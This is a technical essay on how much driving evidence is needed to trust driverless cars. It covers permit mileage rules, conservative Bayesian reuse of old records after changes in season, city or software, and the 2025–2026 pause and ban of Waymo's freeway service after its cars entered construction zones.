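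A software update can also break the calculation's assumption that the chance of a mishap stays constant. If the developer can show convincingly that the update doesn't make the car less safe, the old record still counts, and using it can only make the estimate too pessimistic. Otherwise, the horizon is a multiple of only the use since the update. A company that updates its cars every month and can't show this never has more than a month of clean operation to multiply.

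### California's permit stages

California's rules also make developers progress in stages, but define the stages mainly by the degree of supervision. Under regulations adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy vehicles commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The table shows the autonomous miles required on public roads for a vehicle that will eventually drive without anyone at the wheel.

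| Vehicle | With a safety driver, before driverless testing | Without a driver, before deployment | Before each later widening of the deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Car | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The manufacturer must drive these miles throughout the domain where it intends to operate. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows truck developers to drive up to 400,000 of the first 500,000 miles outside California if they submit the same reports for those miles.

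The last column applies when a manufacturer wants to change its approved operating conditions. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that need an amended permit:

- a different level of automation
- new types of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- new geographic areas
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on fog or snow
- a new make or model of vehicle
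- different days or hours of operation

The list doesn't include adding more vehicles of an approved model or a software update that changes none of these conditions. Under this list, a company could go from 100 cars to 1,000 in the same area without driving any more test miles.

The safety case can also state how many vehicles the manufacturer expects to deploy, and the DMV can ask for more information. If a problem arises, the DMV can cut the number of vehicles in an area or restrict the roads they use. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi companies did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

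The mileage figures can't have come from a calculation of fatal risk. A car with a fatality rate 100 times that of human drivers would still have a 95% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a death. The figures also don't depend on how many vehicles the company plans to run, which any calculation of future harm would have to include.

The miles can reveal more frequent problems. If an event never occurs in 50,000 miles, the rule of three puts its rate below about one in 17,000 miles. This bound is useful for checking hard braking and cars that stop and block the road, both of which manufacturers must report when they apply to deploy driverless cars. But the miles don't have to be free of such events to meet the mileage requirement. The DMV weighs the reports together with the safety case when it decides on the application.

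Suppose a company did complete its 50,000 miles without a mishap and could defend a P of 0.92. Its horizon would be 250,000 miles. A hundred cars, each driving 10,000 kilometres a month like the test cars above, would cover that in 12 days. A California deployment permit, however, remains valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. A permit based on the confidence horizon would allow a set number of vehicle-miles and lapse unless the company returned with a clean record. Renewing every couple of weeks would be a heavy burden at first, but after each clean period the next could be longer.

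### Europe's limit on numbers

The European Union directly limits the number of driverless vehicles. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to sell them for specific uses under a scheme for small production runs, which allows exemptions from some of the usual approval rules. The scheme permits up to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type per year across the Union, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

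When it created the scheme, the European Commission planned to adopt requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. It began lifting the limit in March 2026 with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. A companion European Union regulation adds these parking systems to the rules for approving vehicles in unlimited numbers. Other driverless vehicles remain under the limit.

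Adding 1,500 vehicles a year is steady growth, so the formula for the horizon applies, but it doesn't show why the limit should be 1,500 rather than 150 or 15,000. The limit only loosely restricts how many vehicles are on the road when a fault first appears. It applies to each vehicle type, so two types with the same driving software could together add 3,000 vehicles a year that share the same faults. It also applies only to new registrations, so a type that reaches the limit every year could have 7,500 vehicles on the road after five years. The figure seems to be based more on an existing legal category for small production runs than on any estimate of accident risk.

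For parking, the Commission replaced the limit with technical requirements and tests. The car may not exceed 30 kilometres an hour and must avoid colliding with anything crossing or standing in its path. In the tests, it has to stop for the smallest road user it is designed to detect, at places such as the far side of a curve or the foot of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can require more scenarios. This approach projects safety from staged tests, which is more credible for a car park than for a city because speeds are low and there are few situations to cover. But with no limit on the number of cars, even a rare failure would occur somewhere. If a million cars each parked themselves 200 times a year, a failure in one of every ten million manoeuvres would happen about 20 times a year.

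### Signals that an assumption has failed

Under the UL 4600 standard, a company can use *safety performance indicators* to judge when to stop growing its fleet, which it can't do from a mileage threshold or a limit on fleet size. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim or assumption in the safety case, with a threshold set in advance. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim or assumption has probably failed, and the company has to revise the case even if nobody has been hurt. Before a flight, flight-test teams similarly write down the predicted damping and the largest error they will accept.

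Suppose a safety case assumes the car will detect an obstacle late and brake hard at most once per 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 300,000 miles a week should then have at most three such events a week on average. The company decides beforehand to stop adding cars if it counts eight or more in a week. If the true rate equals the assumed limit, this will happen by chance in about one week in 84. If the true rate is three times as high, it will happen in about two weeks out of three. The company would probably discover its mistake within two weeks, whereas it could take years to see enough fatal crashes to reach the same conclusion.

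An indicator such as late braking is more useful for refuting a claim of safety than for supporting one. Bishop and colleagues note that the main difficulty with such early measures is establishing how they relate to actual accidents. Late braking might stay rare while the cars develop a different problem, such as driving into floodwater.

A fleet-wide count can also miss a problem in a new area. If late braking triples only in a new city that accounts for a tenth of the fleet's miles, the expected weekly total rises from 3 to 3.6, and the count reaches eight in only about 3% of weeks. The company needs a separate count for that city. At 30,000 miles a week, the company would need ten weeks of data from the city to detect the tripling as reliably as one week of fleet-wide data would detect a tripling across the whole fleet. It should not add cars in the city faster than this count can reveal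 a problem.

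## New seasons, cities and software versions: how much old evidence still counts

A company that takes its cars into a new city has a long record, but none of it comes from that city. Assessors usually either count the old record in full or discard it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, comes close to discarding it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* that the standard accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, which they find too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to work out how much less.

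A company that discards its old evidence would have to pay to drive tens of millions of test miles again in every new city and after every software update.

### Counting part of a winter record

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose a way to count part of the old record. They consider a car that has driven through a winter without a failure and will now drive in the same city, with the same software, in summer. Let A be its probability of failure per driving scenario in winter, and B the same for summer. The assessor has to defend three beliefs:

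- With probability θ, A is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
- With probability θ, B is no higher than ε.
- With probability φ, B is no higher than A, so summer is no worse than winter.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) then calculates the lowest confidence, consistent with these beliefs, that B is no higher than some limit p. The winter record counts towards the summer claim only because of the belief about φ.

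In their example, ε is one failure in 10,000 scenarios, p is one in 1,000, θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.9. They justify φ by the share of adverse situations, such as rain and poor visibility, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer, but they don't show how these percentages give 0.9. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, they report a guaranteed confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, after which the benefit levels off. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The example is a numerical illustration, not a field trial, and the paper omits the proof.

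The published figures seem too high for the beliefs as stated. Suppose that the assessor considers only four kinds of car possible:

| Prior probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer | Chance of 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.887 |
| 10% | fails every time | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 10% | just above 1 in 1,000 | just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.301 |
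| 10% | never fails | just above 1 in 1,000 | 0.819 |

This prior satisfies all three beliefs. A guarantee has to hold for every such prior, so the guaranteed confidence cannot exceed the confidence for this one. Bayes' rule gives a confidence of 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it. The general formula that Salako and colleagues derived for these beliefs also gives 0.847. Perhaps the 2026 calculation includes an assumption that the paper does not mention. On the corrected figures, the winter record adds two percentage points of confidence instead of five and a half, about as much as 160 more summer scenarios would.

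The table also shows why the benefit levels off. A car that never fails in winter but does badly in summer would always produce a clean winter record, so no amount of winter driving can count against that possibility. With φ = 0.9, the assessor leaves a 10% probability for such a car. Under the 2021 formula, confidence peaks at about 0.858 after about 2,200 winter scenarios, then declines as the clean winter record makes such a car more probable.

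Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for a car that moves from one city to another. They set the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers, whose death rate they round to one per 100 million miles. With θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.95, their formula gives these requirements for 95% confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers:

| Miles without a death in the old city | Miles without a death needed in the new city |
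|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

After ten billion clean miles in the old city, the company would need more new miles than the 75.5 million it would need with no old record. An assessor who finds this absurd presumably believes that a car can't be nearly perfect in one city and dangerous in the next. The assessor could remove the effect by adding that belief to the analysis and giving reasons for it.

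### When fewer hard situations mean more failures

The case for φ = 0.9 depends on summer having fewer adverse scenarios, but having fewer of them doesn't ensure fewer failures. Suppose the car fails in one of every 1,000 adverse scenarios and one of every 100,000 ordinary ones. It fails 14.9 times per 100,000 scenarios in winter and 9.9 times in summer. Now suppose one in nine of the adverse summer scenarios involves something the car never met in winter, such as children running through the spray of an open hydrant, and the car fails in one of every 100 of these. Adverse scenarios still make up 9% of the summer total, but the summer failure rate rises to 18.9 per 100,000, which is higher than the winter rate.

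The example also moves to easier conditions, while most extensions move to harder ones, such as from dry roads to snow or from supervised driving to driving alone. An assessor can't honestly claim a high φ for these. Salako and colleagues' formulas show that when φ is no higher than θ, the old record adds nothing. The assessor's doubt is then large enough to allow for the possibility that every car that would do badly in the new conditions had a perfect record in the old ones.

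A developer can sometimes make its tests harder than the planned use. If the company tests mostly in rain, at night and near schools, the new city may be easier than the tests, and a high φ becomes plausible. Salako and colleagues attach two conditions to this argument. Each kind of situation must be the same in the tests as in the new city, and the tests must include more of the kinds in which the system fails most often. The company therefore has to know in advance in which situations its car fails most often.

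### Reweighting the record by situation

If the log records the situation as well as the outcome, an assessor can replace the general belief φ with a calculation. The overall failure rate is

t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + t₃q₃ + …

where each t is the share of trips in one kind of situation and each q is the failure rate in it. To predict the rate in a new city, the assessor keeps the old values of q and puts in the new city's shares. In this invented example, the old record consists of a million trips:

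| Situation | Trips in the old record | Failures | Failures per 100,000 trips | Share of trips, old city | Share of trips, new city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 900,000 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Rain | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 35% |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | unknown | 0% | 5% |

The car failed 1.9 times per 100,000 trips in the old city. In the new one, dry and rainy trips alone will produce 0.6 + 3.5 = 4.1 failures per 100,000 trips, more than twice the old rate, although the car is no worse.

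Snow accounts for 5% of trips, and the car's failure rate in snow is unknown. If the car drives as well in snow as in rain, the overall rate is 4.6 failures per 100,000 trips. If it fails on one snowy trip in 100, the overall rate is 54. Reweighting the old trips can't show which figure is right, because none of them were in snow. Leaving snow out and scaling the dry and rain shares up to 100% gives 4.3, but this assumes the car does as well in snow as it does on average in dry weather and rain.

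The calculation shows how much snow testing the company needs. To keep failures in snow below one per 100,000 total trips, the car must fail on fewer than one in 5,000 snowy trips. By the rule of three, showing this takes 15,000 snowy trips without a failure.

Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty in sparse data. Ten failures in rain are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 100,000 trips. Across that range, the overall failure rate varies by only 1.4 per 100,000 trips in the old city, but by 4.8 in the new city, where it rains more.

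The method assumes that "rain" means the same in both cities. If one has drizzle and the other has cloudbursts, the assessor has to split the category, which leaves fewer trips in each. Ten factors with three levels each make 59,049 combinations, and most would have no trips in any record. The log must also be detailed enough to sort trips into suitably narrow categories. Salako and Muhammad give the example of dry urban driving by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software.

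The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because of a situation that had never occurred on Ariane 4. Its engineers had reused Ariane 4's navigation unit and cut back testing because of the unit's good record. According to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration crashed both the main computer and the backup. Even all 116 flights that Ariane 4 made up to 2003 would have given no evidence of how the software behaved on a flight path that Ariane 4 never flew.

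An operational profile can also change without anyone moving or altering the system. Schäbe and Braband discuss the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They roughly estimate that it had given 50,000 treatments before the first incident. One of its software faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. New operators were too slow to trigger it, so the risk grew as they became more skilled.

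### Measuring how well a record matches the new conditions

*Representativeness* is how closely the mix of situations in the evidence matches the mix that the system will meet. One measure is the total variation distance,

D = ½ × (sum of the differences between the two shares for each situation, ignoring signs).

It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. For the two cities in the example, it is ½ × (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30.

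Earlier methods treated the real-world mix as known. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, estimate it from limited data and report the distance as a range. The assessor states an expected share y for each situation, and how many observed trips, m, that expectation is worth. If k of n observed trips were in that situation, the estimated share is

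(m × y + k) / (m + n).

Suppose the assessor expects snow on 5% of trips and then sees none in 100. If that expectation is given the same weight as 5 observed trips, the estimated share is 0.24%. If it is given the weight of 20, the estimate is 0.83%. The gap between these estimates shows how much the answer still depends on the assessor's opinion. But the calculation treats the 100 trips as a fair sample of the year. If they all took place in July, more July trips would bring the estimates closer together, but they would still be wrong for the year as a whole.

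In the paper's own example, 1,600 artificial test scenarios cover 32 combinations of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, and deliberately include extra difficult conditions. The distance between the test mix and the estimated real-world mix is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and the paper concludes that the scenarios are highly representative. However, the 1,600 "observed" trips used in the estimate seem to be the test scenarios themselves, which would pull the estimate almost all the way to the test mix. The distance between the test mix and the real-world frequencies that the paper assumes is about 0.11. The method is still sound, but an assessor has to use separate data for the real-world mix. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that both mixes often come from the same limited data and share its biases.

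Even a correctly measured distance doesn't account for how dangerous each situation is. If the failure rate in each situation stays the same, the overall failure rates of two mixes at distance D can differ by as much as D times the gap between the highest and lowest of these rates. If the car might fail every time in some rare situation, a distance of 0.0045 would allow one extra failure in about 220 scenarios. The goal in the winter-to-summer example is to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. The designers plan to use the distance to justify φ, but they would also need a limit on how often the car could fail in the situations whose frequency differs between the mixes.

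*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which identifies conditions that the record doesn't cover. It maps the tested conditions by placing a small region around each recorded point, and it flags new conditions that are too far from all the points. This could warn a company that its cars had entered conditions absent from its data. However, repeated visits to the same conditions don't change the map, so a condition met once counts as covered just as much as one met a thousand times. An assessor still needs the number of trips and failures in each region.

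### After a software update

The winter-to-summer calculation assumes that the software stays the same. An update can change the failure rate in every situation, and reweighting the old rates cannot account for that. The assessor instead needs reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, and that reason will depend on what the update changed.

Salako and colleagues would limit φ, the confidence that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one, by how often similar repairs have made similar systems less reliable, even when engineers have repaired a known fault and expect an improvement. A company would need 18 harmless repairs in a row to justify 95% confidence in the next, by the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2). It would also have to know that each repair was harmless, which may require a long test every time. Adding an independent safety monitor that can only stop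 dangerous actions supports a higher φ, because the new version should then fail only where the old one would also have failed. For a driverless car, this holds only where stopping is safe.

A small doubt can outweigh a good record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old version whose failure rate is known exactly. Say it fails on one use in 10,000, and the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse. The worst-case expected failure rate of the new version is then

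0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0501,

or about one failure in 20 uses, because the assessor has set no limit on how bad a botched update could be. A short test of the new version helps a great deal. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the worst-case expected rate falls to about 0.012%, because a badly broken version would almost certainly have failed by then. An assessor who had no old version to refer to and treated all failure rates as equally likely would get about 0.1% from the same test. The old record therefore improves the estimate by a factor of eight, but only once the new version has passed a test of its own.

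Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's reliability as the prior for a new version can be too optimistic, even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version is equally likely to have a failure rate of one in 1,000 uses or one in ten. The new version has the same rate in the good case, but its developers have reduced the rate in the bad case to one in 100. If the new version passes 100 tests, an assessor using the old prior concludes that its expected failure rate is 0.10%, because a version that failed once in ten uses would almost never pass them all. But a version that fails once in 100 uses has a 37% chance of passing, so the tests are less able to rule out the bad case, and the correct figure is 0.36%.

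Companies also have to keep separate records for each version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a phased update can leave several versions operating at once, and calls for processes to ensure they interact safely. If a tenth of the fleet has the new version, a million incident-free fleet miles may include only 100,000 on that version. An assessor who credits all of them to the new version assumes that the update changed nothing.

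### Proven-in-use rules

Several safety standards let a manufacturer substitute a component's record of past use for some of the usual development evidence, if the component is "proven in use". Schäbe and Braband set out the statistical conditions for such an argument. The old environment must be typical of the new one, the manufacturer must be able to observe and record every failure, and it must know how long each unit was in use. They add that a component with a repaired bug usually counts as a different component, and few driverless fleets could go long without such a repair.

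IEC 61508 requires 300,000 hours of use without a dangerous failure for the lowest of its four safety levels, according to Schäbe and Braband. By the rule of three, this shows a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, which is the standard's limit for that level. The railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours for its two highest levels, along with at least two years of experience on different equipment, a safety analysis and documentation of even minor changes. A million failure-free hours show only that the rate is below three per million hours, about 30 times the limit for the lower of those two levels, so the rest of the confidence has to come from the safety analysis and the other evidence.

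The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, seems to make old evidence easier to use than the identical-conditions rule of IEC 61508 does. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes "proven in use" as an exceptional way to bypass the ISO 26262 development process. The component may come from another vehicle model or even another safety-related industry, but the manufacturer has to show that the two uses are similar enough.

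Other regulators compare the new system with an existing one. Littlewood and colleagues cite two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that such rules don't specify how much weight a judgement of equivalence should have once new evidence arrives. A regulator could ask the manufacturer to state its confidence in that judgement as a number, then use the number to set the length of the new test.

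## Waymo on freeways: approved, paused, restored and stopped

When Waymo extended its driverless service from city streets to freeways, it had to judge how far its existing safety record applied to the new roads. Its cars had driven tens of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly all of them on streets. On freeways they would drive faster and encounter closed ramps and lanes where road crews were working. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, paused them the following spring, resumed them in the summer, and stopped them again in November 2026 on California's orders.

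### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo employees, describes how the company decides that a release is ready. A release is a particular combination of vehicle, software, permitted conditions and places. Waymo judges each release by twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three groups.

Three criteria concern engineering. Staff analyse the hazards that could arise from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse, look for ways an attacker could get in, and check that the system meets each of its written requirements. Six more concern how the car will drive:

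- whether it avoids collisions when another road user causes a conflict
- how often it will collide, at each level of severity
- how often it will stop, slow down or get stranded where it shouldn't
- whether it obeys traffic rules
- how it behaves around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- how it copes with situations that could cause severe injuries

Under the last three criteria, staff rate each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, track any risk above "very low" until someone has approved a resolution, and monitor the cars in service.

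Most of the driving criteria are projections based on simulation, closed-track tests and driving on public roads, including supervised test drives. To test collision avoidance, engineers compare the car's response to a conflict with that of a model of a human driver who is sober and looking at the danger. To predict the collision rate, they combine collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service with others that simulation suggests would have happened. Some of these records come from older releases that Waymo considers similar enough to the new one. After launch, Waymo compares its predictions with field data, as its *Safe to Deploy* explains.

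Each method has an expert who reports on the release. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on these reports, and a Safety Board decides. The board can exclude conditions such as dense fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage and divide the miles among cities. A mileage cap is much like the permit for a set number of vehicle-miles that a confidence horizon would justify, except that Waymo sets the cap and decides when to raise it.

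Favarò and colleagues set no pass thresholds for the criteria. They argue that companies and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. No criterion takes priority over the others, and the board combines them by judgement, so an outsider can't work out how confident Waymo was, or should have been, when it approved freeways. For a change this large, the company also reviews whether its staff can support the new service and handle incidents.

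### What a simulation of fatal crashes could show

In 2021, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested the company's driving software on reconstructions of real fatal crashes. They were able to reconstruct 72 crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo then ran its driverless service. They replaced one vehicle in each crash with a simulated Waymo and ran the events again.

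In 52 runs, the Waymo replaced the vehicle whose unexpected manoeuvre had started the crash, and it avoided a collision every time. In another 39, it replaced the vehicle that had to react. It avoided 82% of those collisions and reduced the severity of a further 10%. In the remaining three runs (8%), another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, much as it had hit the original car.

Even if the results are accurate, 52 successes in 52 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6% at 95% confidence. The choice of crashes is a bigger limitation. All of them had happened to human drivers, so a car that keeps to the speed limit and cannot be impaired by alcohol would avoid many of them by driving normally, and the sample could not include a crash that only a Waymo would cause. The results also depend on how accurately the team reconstructed each crash and on how other road users would have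 behaved around a different driver, which nobody can check for a single case. The study was not meant to show how Waymo's driverless cars would handle a closed freeway lane, because they did not use freeways at the time.

### The record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's data page. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That comes to roughly 183 such crashes, compared with 1,024 expected at the human rate. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about 3 and 58.

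The distance is close to the 275 million miles without a fatal accident that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. It doesn't satisfy the test, though, because Waymo's main tables count deaths together with serious injuries. The miles also come from many software versions.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the benchmark to compensate. Without this correction the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where it drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages.

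The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, so two human-driven cars that hit each other count twice. This is correct because Waymo's rate also counts its own vehicles. Dividing the number of human crashes by the miles driven by all the cars involved would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The overall figure depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. In Los Angeles, where the human benchmark is much lower, Waymo's rate is 65% below it.

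A breakdown by type of crash shows where the improvement comes from. The table covers most of the injury crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 389 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 81 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 86 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 70 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 56 |
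| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 56 |
| Follow-on crash after another collision | 55 | 23 | 32 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 35 |

This agrees with the simulation in one respect. Waymo avoids most crashes at intersections but is much less able to prevent other drivers from rear-ending it.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. The main difficulty is that driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report real crashes to anyone. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with this by reading the reports of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash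 if the vehicle had been an ordinary car, without costly sensors or a company's name on its side. They decided that 22% of the crashes definitely or possibly met this test.

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the cars had 64 crashes judged to deserve a police report in about 50 million miles. That is 68% below the rate of police-recorded crashes among human drivers in the same areas. The judgement is subjective, but if twice as many of Waymo's crashes had deserved a report, its rate would still have been 36% lower.

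Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo claims a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but it counts injury crashes over a longer period and compares its cars with people driving in the same dense districts, while the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area. The researchers relied on Waymo's own mileage figures because no national rule requires companies to report mileage.

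Teoh and colleagues also excluded freeways from the human figures, because Waymo's driverless cars had not used them during the study period. Employees did take some freeway rides in Phoenix without a safety driver in 2024, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that Waymo has fewer crashes than human drivers on city streets, but neither compares it with human drivers on freeways.

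### From the first rides to the recall

Waymo began running robotaxis on California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. A year later, it offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

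The first incidents happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. These dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

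Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée during one of the May incidents. He said the car sped up among the construction signs while police pursued it (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

Waymo restricted freeway driving again after 18 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall. A software recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and the cars can usually stay on the road. This one covered all 3,871 vehicles whose software could drive on freeways without a human. According to Waymo, the cause was that the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

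The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and allowed remote staff to help more once a car was inside a zone. It installed the update between 16 and 29 June. Waymo wrote in its report that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the cars' return to late July, starting with Phoenix on 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers.

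The recall report describes these changes but gives no test results for them. It also shows that the April measures had addressed a narrower problem. In April, cars missed signs for closures that road authorities had planned, and a better list of planned closures would help with that. In May, cars drove between cones partly because they were avoiding something else, and a list of closures might not have prevented that.

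### California's order

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic while a crew cleared debris. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block it with their patrol cars, and that the Highway Patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

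The California DMV issued its order on 11 November and made it public on 17 November. The order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state and has no end date, but it does not affect service on city streets. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where construction workers were present (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). According to CBS News, the DMV noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

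Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. According to Potter, it called them "largely isolated". But on the same day it stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require. It is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns intersections where a police officer or emergency worker directs traffic, and Waymo had finished an update for this on 6 November. In early December both the order and the national pause still appeared to be in force.

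Waymo may not have been able to tell by then that its summer fix had failed. Cars had entered construction zones on three days in the roughly six months between the start of public freeway rides and the May pause, or about once every two months. If the fix had made no difference, there would still have been about a 20% chance of no incidents in the 99 days from 29 July to 5 November. It would have taken six months without an incident to bring that chance down to 5%. These figures are rough, because the amount of freeway driving changed during the year, but they show that three clean months would have been weak evidence that the fix had worked.

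The calculation uses days because the entries were not independent. The sixteen cars in these incidents entered construction zones on only four days. Waymos run the same software, so several approaching the same cones may all make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misreads a closure is usually the only one to do so that night.

### What the street record could say about freeways

Waymo's street record was relevant to a regulator deciding in 2025 whether to allow its cars on freeways. It showed that over millions of miles the cars could detect other vehicles, keep a safe distance and stay in their lane, which a car must also be able to do on a freeway.

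The size of the advantage is much harder to transfer to freeways. In the table of crash types, intersections, pedestrians and cyclists account for 531 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided, or 63%, and all three are rare on freeways. Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes, which can happen on any road, was only 48% below the benchmark. The freeway advantage could therefore be smaller than 82%, but it could also be larger if the car's constant attention matters more at high speed. As in the city with no record of snow, reweighting the street data can't settle this.

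None of this shows that Waymo crashes more often on freeways than on streets, or more often than human drivers do on freeways. Federal crash reports record the type of road. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one from May 2026 of a driverless Waymo colliding with a passenger car on a freeway, with no reported injuries. Calculating a freeway crash rate from such reports would also require the number of freeway miles, but Waymo's page gives only one mileage total for each city. If that total includes freeway miles, the comparison with a streets-only benchmark is also less exact.

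Even a good freeway crash rate would have provided little evidence about safety in construction zones. A car that drives through an active zone and hits nobody adds miles to the record and no crashes. Suppose, for illustration, that each entry into a zone has a 10% chance of injuring someone, a risk no road crew would accept. The 13 entries in April and May would then lead to 1.3 expected injury crashes. Adding these to the 183 in Waymo's record would raise its overall rate by less than 1%, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

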